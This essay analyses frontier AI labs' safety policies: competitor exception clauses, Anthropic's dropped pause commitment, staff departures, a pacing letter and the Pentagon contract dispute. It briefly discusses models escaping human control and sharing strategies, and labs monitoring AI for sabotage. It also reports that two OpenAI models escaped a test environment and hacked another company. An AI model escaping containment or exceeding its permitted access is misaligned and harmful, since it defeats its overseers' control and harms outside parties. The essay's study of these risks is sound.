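Neither OpenAI's first framework nor Google DeepMind's contained a similar exception. Both companies added one in their second versions, within about six months of Anthropic's change. So Anthropic, which did more than any other company to establish written safety rules, was also the first to publish a broad exception to them. Its two main rivals may not have copied it, since all three companies faced the same competition and the exception is a fairly obvious one.

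OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, which should at least prevent it from quietly lowering a safeguard on these grounds.

But a company that writes its own rules can relax them without a competitor clause. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main worry at that level was large numbers of people getting past the filters, and the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk. This reasoning, which may well be right, does not involve rivals.

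### Does matching a careless rival add any risk?

To use one of these clauses honestly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how the companies would establish any of this.

Developers have trouble measuring the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added the ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them. Developers would know much less about a competitor's model. Published test results may be incomplete, use different methods or exaggerate what a model can do. A developer that believes an exaggerated claim could give up a useful safeguard because it thinks a rival's model already poses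 the same danger.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them confidential, and a model's behavior may not reveal what its developer did before release. For example, xAI did not publish a system card describing Grok 4's filters until six weeks after the model came out. A rival that examined the model before then could easily have underestimated them. Commercial pressure makes such mistakes more likely, because a company that wants to cut costs or release sooner has a reason to believe its competitors are careless.

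The third judgement depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a small chatbot company has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, perhaps by persuading them to stop taking a medicine they need. The leading company has 500 million users and harms one in a million. The small company causes 100 cases a year and the leader causes 500. The leader notices that its rival harms users at ten times its own rate and considers relaxing its own safeguards.

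| What the leader does | Leader's rate of harm | Leader's cases | Rival's cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Stays twice as careful as the rival | 1 in 200,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 2,600 |
| Matches the rival | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

If the leader matches its rival, the number of people harmed rises from 600 to 5,100. If it stays twice as careful as the rival, the total still more than quadruples. That would meet OpenAI's condition about remaining more protective than the other developer, and only its separate condition about overall risk would rule it out. A looser rival usually has far fewer users than the leader, so for accidents like these, the rival's carelessness is a very weak justification for the leader to loosen its own rules.

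Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If 20 people want help making a pathogen and all of them know that the small company's model will give it, the leader's filter stops nobody. This is the best case for the clauses, but it holds only if attackers are well informed and can switch easily. If five of the 20 have only heard of the leader's product, or can't get a downloadable model to run, the leader's filter stops those five. Attackers may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either one alone. Williams and colleagues doubt that any of these complications can safely be ignored, and they think the use of two models is particularly likely to matter.

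Marginal reasoning works better for protection against theft, because a spy has little reason to steal a model if an equally capable one is free to download. The EU's code of practice seems to let developers take open models into account when deciding how much security they need, though it is less clear whether they may do the same for filters.

The reasoning is weakest for models that might escape human control, because the existence of one dangerous model doesn't make a second harmless. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, adding a second with the same risk raises the chance to almost 2%, assuming the two are independent. If both escaped, they might also exchange code or strategies, which would increase the danger.

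### How one careless developer could lower everyone's standards

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could erode safety even if companies made every one of these judgements correctly.

The first happens suddenly, when one developer releases a very capable model with weak safeguards and several others lower theirs at about the same time to avoid a disadvantage. The least careful capable developer then sets the standard for the rest. A dissenter with looser rules lowers the industry's minimum, but other companies' promises stay intact unless they contain these clauses, which can give those companies written permission to do less whether or not the dissenter wins any of their customers.

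Erosion can also be gradual. Suppose six companies have competitor clauses, and each makes one change a year that raises total risk by 3%. Each company can truthfully say its change is small, but total risk is 19% higher after one year and 70% higher after three. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real, because each company assesses its own decision and no company is responsible for the total.

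Small changes can also lead to others. When a model falls below the critical threshold, Meta weighs the benefits of a release as well as its risks, so it might decide that a useful model needs only light safeguards. Another company could then treat that model as part of its baseline and relax its own safeguards.

The courts might discourage developers from weakening safeguards to match their rivals. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each owner could say that the man would have fallen ill even without working in their mine, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because a rival had none would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

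### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence on policy. Economists call this a collective action problem, because no developer gains by holding back alone.

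Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a situation that it concedes "has not yet arisen". It is also unclear whether restraint by one company would do more harm than good. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three racing labs made a catastrophe less likely. But the labs in the model are all equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's worry that a more reckless company could take the lead.

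Anthropic's old policy also put the people assessing a model under pressure to find that it was not dangerous, because declaring that it had crossed a threshold might force a pause. This is a more convincing argument for the rewrite, because it would apply even if Anthropic had no careless rivals.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unconditional part is strongest for dangers Anthropic already has safeguards against. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. If a model could help a well-funded team develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as these to a wider range of uses.

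For more advanced abilities, Anthropic promises to take specific steps but doesn't guarantee the result. If AI systems could sabotage the work of organisations that rely on them, Anthropic will report on the systems' abilities and how it monitors them. If AI dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic's steps will include logging all critical development work, using AI to check the logs for suspicious behaviour, and running unusually ambitious security projects.

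Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its own commitments. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. At the higher thresholds, this would probably require security good enough to stop most theft attempts by hostile states. Anthropic used to present some of these measures as its own obligations, but it now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

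Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards on paper and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker future safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Both versions are conditional, but they could lead to different results. If two labs follow the old rule, each starts with strong safeguards and neither gives the other a reason to weaken its own. If both follow the new rule and neither is clearly ahead, each waits for the other to improve, and both may leave their safeguards unchanged.

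### Reports and goals in place of a pause

To make up for the weaker commitments, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic describes the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must say when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to the danger from competitors' models.

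If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These requirements improve on the old escape clause, but the board and the Trust still have to rely largely on Anthropic's guesses about other companies' models.

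The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October. The work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result itself.

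The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Williams and Freund still think the reports and the roadmap are valuable, because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

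### When Anthropic would still slow down

An appendix to the new policy sets out commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. It would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled, provided the doubling plausibly came largely from automation and seemed likely to lead to further acceleration.

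| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | It will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
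| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but will not necessarily delay anything |

The two promises to delay leave a large gap. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything if several developers reach this level at about the same time and at least one of them can't show that its model is safe. Given how close the leading companies are, this situation seems more likely than either of the first two in the table. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. The mere existence of a looser dissenter with a strong enough model could therefore weaken what Anthropic has promised to do.

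The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported in February that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The promise in version 3.4 is weaker. Anthropic's commitment as leader applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, so the commitment may not apply even if no competitor has released one. Anthropic may rarely have that evidence, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

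Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead resembles the restraint strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in the model the firms keep holding back together after the rival catches up. Anthropic's promise ends when it loses its lead, and what happens next depends on whether its competitors are careful too.

The commitment to match a better safeguard is the only one of these competitor clauses designed purely to raise standards. Williams and Freund think it supports a race to the top and want other companies to copy it. It covers even expensive measures, because Anthropic compares its own cost with its competitor's. If a rival spends heavily on a better filter and Anthropic could build one for the same amount, the commitment applies. But Anthropic doesn't have to hold back a model while it catches up, so a competitor could more easily shame it into spending money than into delaying a release.

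Anthropic can still pause when it has not promised to. It clarified this in April 2026, and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy and specifically warned that it might abandon important commitments if other developers had not made similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to keep them. He also thinks that some of the strongest security measures are not currently possible, so Anthropic could not have kept some of its old promises just by trying harder. He thinks sufficient regulation looks unlikely too, so Anthropic could not count on governments to make its competitors keep similar promises.

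Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to agree with much of this. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its pause commitment and actually paused, which it believed would lose it its place at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment but used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

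The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise, but argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it still broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic, and for labs and governments to reach agreements with one another. In a later post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also thinks Anthropic should try hard to follow its own recommendations for the industry, which it presents as what safety would require.

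The critics have the better case on the history. The escape clause made the promise conditional from 2024, but Anthropic put the promise in the summary and the condition in a footnote. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was unconditional. Rivals will also find it harder to trust Anthropic in any future agreement, because it has already withdrawn one famous promise.

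The defenders are more persuasive about what Anthropic should have done by 2026, because keeping a promise to pause that it did not intend to honor would have misled people for longer. But Anthropic could honestly have promised more in its place. Williams and Freund suggest it could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. These commitments would have burdened the company far less than a pause, and no competitor could have made them pointless. Williams and Freund also say that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

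Companies that copied Anthropic's framework might now also copy its retreat and cite Anthropic as the reason, without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

### The first test of the new rules

The first serious test of the policy has been deciding whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research. METR reviewed part of the company's August Risk Report with access to private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

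The threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly that the acceleration was less than that, while METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. If they could not be sure even with the company's own data, Anthropic will find it very hard to reach the confident conclusion about a competitor that the appendix requires.

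On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. So it is unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model as its promises about competitors use the term. Those promises also cover models it will "imminently develop", but Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

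Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Version 3.4 was still its policy when Zinner wrote on 12 November, but UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, not a response to any particular safety or security risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A voluntary delay can make models as safe as one the policy requires. But if Anthropic was free to choose this delay, it is also free to choose differently next time, so its competitors have less reason to count on another.

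## Do people who leave take the safety norms with them?

A company's conduct depends more on its employees when its written rules are less binding. An employee who wants more caution can stay and argue for it, or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "voice" and "exit" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

Hirschman's examples included Nigeria's railways, whose poor service never produced much demand for reform. As Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the most dissatisfied customers had moved their freight to private truckers, so the railways no longer heard from the people most likely to complain. In a reprinted extract, Hirschman (1994) wrote of voice, his term for complaint, being "fatally weakened" when a firm's most quality-conscious customers leave. But complaints are also ineffective unless people can leave, because a manager can safely ignore someone who has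 nowhere else to go.

Cautious staff who leave an AI lab can raise or lower safety standards. They can build a stricter rival, and the old lab may then have to become more careful to keep its remaining cautious staff. But those who leave can no longer restrain the old lab from inside.

The founders of breakaway companies are unlikely to be typical of the staff they leave behind. In *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2010) built a theory of such companies around disagreements over strategy, which earlier research had identified as an important reason employees resign to start a rival. If founders leave for this reason, the old company loses the people who disagreed most with its management.

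Suppose nine senior people at a lab disagree about how many weeks to test a new model before release. They favour 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks, and the lab adopts the median, which is five. The three most cautious then leave and found a rival that tests for ten weeks. The median among the remaining six is three and a half weeks, so the original lab now tests for that long. Average testing across the two labs is 6.75 weeks, up from 5, but the shortest testing period has fallen from 5 weeks to 3.5. The original lab would have to add a week and a half in response to the rival's example just to undo the effect of the departures.

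The old lab might have lowered its standards even if everyone had stayed. Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that some employees leave to continue with ideas their company is already abandoning. If those ideas are about safety, the departures are partly a result of falling standards, and the new company may save an approach that would otherwise have disappeared.

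### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years.

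Sutskever tried to change OpenAI from within before he left. As a board member, he voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Kahn's sources said he was the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power. Five of them said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman, while another said the team had been short from the beginning.

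This resembles Hirschman's account, except that Sutskever lost his influence in a failed confrontation months before he resigned. If the shortage did begin earlier, OpenAI was neglecting its promise while its strongest advocate for safety research was still there.

Leike resigned within days of Sutskever, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded its long-term safety team and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said their work would be more closely integrated with its research teams.

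More people left OpenAI over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI remained. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but he had worked there and knew people who stayed, some of whom were doing similar work on other teams. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

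OpenAI did change its safety oversight after the departures. Later in May it created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the committee would be led by Altman, the chief executive, who had just dismantled the safety team. In August Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, joined the board. In September OpenAI took Altman off the committee, made Kolter its chair and gave it the power to delay a release. These changes are a real improvement, though the committee still depends largely on company staff for its information.

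OpenAI also promised to change its exit agreements, which had required departing staff to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was fixing its paperwork. The change matters for later disputes because former staff who can speak freely can still put pressure on the company.

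OpenAI's safety teams have been less stable. In September 2024 it created a "mission alignment" team to promote its stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. Early in 2026 it disbanded that team too and reassigned its seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Researchers spread among product teams probably have less power to object than a group with its own leader and budget, though the reorganisation doesn't prove that their earlier work has stopped.

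OpenAI seems to have responded to the departures by strengthening formal oversight, but not by giving its safety researchers the computing power they had asked for. Bad publicity may explain the new oversight better than fear of losing more staff.

### Where the leavers went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue his work. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company founded by former OpenAI staff.

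When a safety researcher changes employers, the industry still has the same number of safety researchers. The move helps if the new lab gives them more computing power, listens to them more or shares more of what they find. Leike had complained that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power, so his move to Anthropic probably did some good. It may also have left OpenAI with fewer people able to recognise a dangerous model, and given Anthropic more than it needed.

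Sutskever started a stricter lab, Safe Superintelligence, rather than joining an existing one. Anthropic influenced its rivals by publishing a detailed policy, releasing models that outsiders could test and taking part in debates about new laws. Safe Superintelligence doesn't use most of these methods. Its launch statement names no capability thresholds or safeguards, so other labs had nothing specific to copy. Because the company plans to sell only a safe superintelligence, it avoids the pressure to release a new chatbot every few months, but it doesn't offer customers a safer alternative in the meantime.

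Safe Superintelligence's business model was designed to protect safety from commercial pressure. Investors valued the company at about $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product for sale. The model did not keep Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, from leaving for Meta that summer. The company's clearest effect on the industry so far is that Sutskever works there instead of at another lab, and it is hard to find any safety practice elsewhere that began there.

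### Safety or pay?

A few famous researchers may not be typical, but two firms have tracked larger numbers of staff. For its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees stay at a lab for two years. The data company Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, and Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

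| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) did not update them. Meta's figure is for the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, so the data can't show whether a developer with looser rules has trouble keeping cautious staff.

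SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire does not mention adjusting for the companies' sizes, which could greatly affect these ratios. If a lab with 2,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other, 40 people go one way and 10 the other. The ratio is then 4 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to move.

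Zeki's ratios have a similar problem, because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one it loses. According to Zeki, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. So Anthropic seems better at keeping people, even after a rough correction for growth. Some of the remaining difference may be because more of Anthropic's staff are new and still waiting to receive their shares.

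Neither dataset shows why people moved. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to the freedom it gives researchers, its flexible working arrangements and the popularity of Claude among programmers. It does not mention safety. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the recent departures there, including large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. DeepMind had also made it harder for researchers to publish their work.

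Where people went after leaving DeepMind also suggests that safety was not their main reason for leaving. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If safety were the main reason, Meta should have attracted far fewer people than Anthropic, because it got a much lower grade in the AI Safety Index.

Meta's recruiting campaign in the summer of 2025, by contrast, relied openly on money. Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, and Altman said some of his staff had been offered signing bonuses of $100 million. OODA Loop reported that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, arguing that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway.

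Those who turned Meta down plausibly did so because they valued Anthropic's mission, but they were not necessarily making a financial sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares were rising rapidly in value. Still, pay alone did not keep people at the companies that offered the most. Safety probably matters a great deal to a minority of researchers, including many who specialise in it, and much less to the average engineer.

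Competition for staff gives a lab a reason to improve its safeguards only if the lab believes that weak ones are driving away people it wants to keep. If it thinks its engineers are leaving for valuable shares, it will offer them more shares instead.

Many new employees did not come from a rival lab. The Pragmatic Engineer lists Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google (often DeepMind), Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks. OpenAI is not on the list, so the 8 to 1 ratio may describe a fairly small group. A lab that more than doubles in size each year also has to teach its safety norms to most of its staff, whatever its founders brought with them.

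People can also move towards more dangerous work. Lilian Weng, who led safety research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026 she left that company, citing her health and a wish for a more focused job. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. OpenAI's own safety framework treats self-improvement as one of the main dangers of AI. Her background might make that work safer, but her moves don't fit a simple pattern of cautious people leaving careless labs for careful ones.

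### Dissent at the stricter lab

Anthropic now has dissenters of its own. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, including at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He published the letter two weeks before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but he did not accuse the company of breaking any particular rule.

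Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he resigned in September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and said they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

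Coxon's motives are easier to judge than most because he left Anthropic two months before he could receive any shares, and he was leaving the industry altogether. But in an interview summarised in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the company would do as the pressure increased, and thought people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. His resignation is therefore stronger evidence about Anthropic's incentives than about its past conduct.

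Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

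Coxon and Hubinger apparently agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. His departure attracted far more attention than an internal memo would have, but he gave up any say in how Anthropic trains its models, while Hubinger kept his. Hubinger's willingness to post this under his own name suggests that Anthropic tolerates more open criticism than Kokotajlo thought OpenAI did in 2024, though one post is weak evidence about a large company.

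Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to reporters' questions about Coxon. Later the same week, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but he had already endorsed the idea in July, so Coxon probably did not change his mind. At most, the attention may have affected when Amodei spoke.

The founders of Anthropic could leave OpenAI and start a company with stricter rules. Someone who finds Anthropic too reckless has fewer options, because joining another leading lab would usually mean accepting weaker rules, and founding a new one would add another competitor. Coxon avoided both problems by leaving the industry, but leaving doesn't create a rival whose example might embarrass Anthropic.

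### Pressure from people who stayed

In July 2026, staff at several labs spoke up together in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the world might need more time if AI began to automate AI research, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

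Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories when the letter came out, and the total later passed 1,200. Zeki counted 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. The two groups don't match exactly, but the signatories were clearly a minority of the people doing this work.

The letter's signatories included unusually senior people, such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it is misleading to describe the letter simply as employees pressuring their bosses. The signatories also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

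Departures may help by spreading people who share a concern across several companies, where they can act together even if they moved for other reasons. Leike signed the letter while at Anthropic and Schulman while at Thinking Machines, alongside former colleagues who had stayed at OpenAI. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who had left OpenAI during the 2025 recruiting campaign, warned in a comment on the letter of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Schulman wrote that the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on this kind of confidence about what rivals think.

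Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to slow AI development, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, so it had reasons to support the letter even without pressure from its staff.

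The two endorsements required very little of the companies, because the letter called for government action and did not call on any employer to delay a model. Schulman went further than the letter and hoped the labs would start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government became involved.

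## Do users and customers reward stricter or looser developers?

Customers could raise or lower safety standards without help from staff or governments. If they prefer careful developers, strict rules bring in money and rivals will copy them out of self-interest. If they prefer permissive ones, developers lose market share with every safeguard they add, and a developer with stricter rules than the leading lab has to relax them or shrink. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, one of its most powerful customers. Its other customers' reactions are some of the best evidence of which kind of developer customers prefer.

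### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to the 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The military used Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* explains that Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov in real time or intervene if someone misused it. But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

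In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its timeline from a court opinion. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon threatened to

- remove Claude from its systems,
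- designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company, and
- invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop the restrictions.

Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

He refused on 26 February. He objected to "any lawful use" partly because the law allows so much surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was less absolute. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability.

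The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as barring contractors from using Claude as a direct part of their military contracts but not for anything else. The Pentagon then ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other developers.

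### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one more than Anthropic had: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The contract is looser than this list. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control", so the clause would not forbid a weapon from acting alone if law and policy allowed it.

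OpenAI relied on technical controls to cover that gap. Its models run only on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI operates its own filters, and employees with security clearance monitor the system in use. OpenAI claimed that these controls protected people better than Anthropic's original contract. It has a point, because Anthropic could not intervene in Claude Gov. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing the rules later.

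On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, the practice Amodei had complained about. Users had been deleting ChatGPT in large numbers for several days, so public pressure probably helped, though OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. OpenAI still stated the same three limits in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

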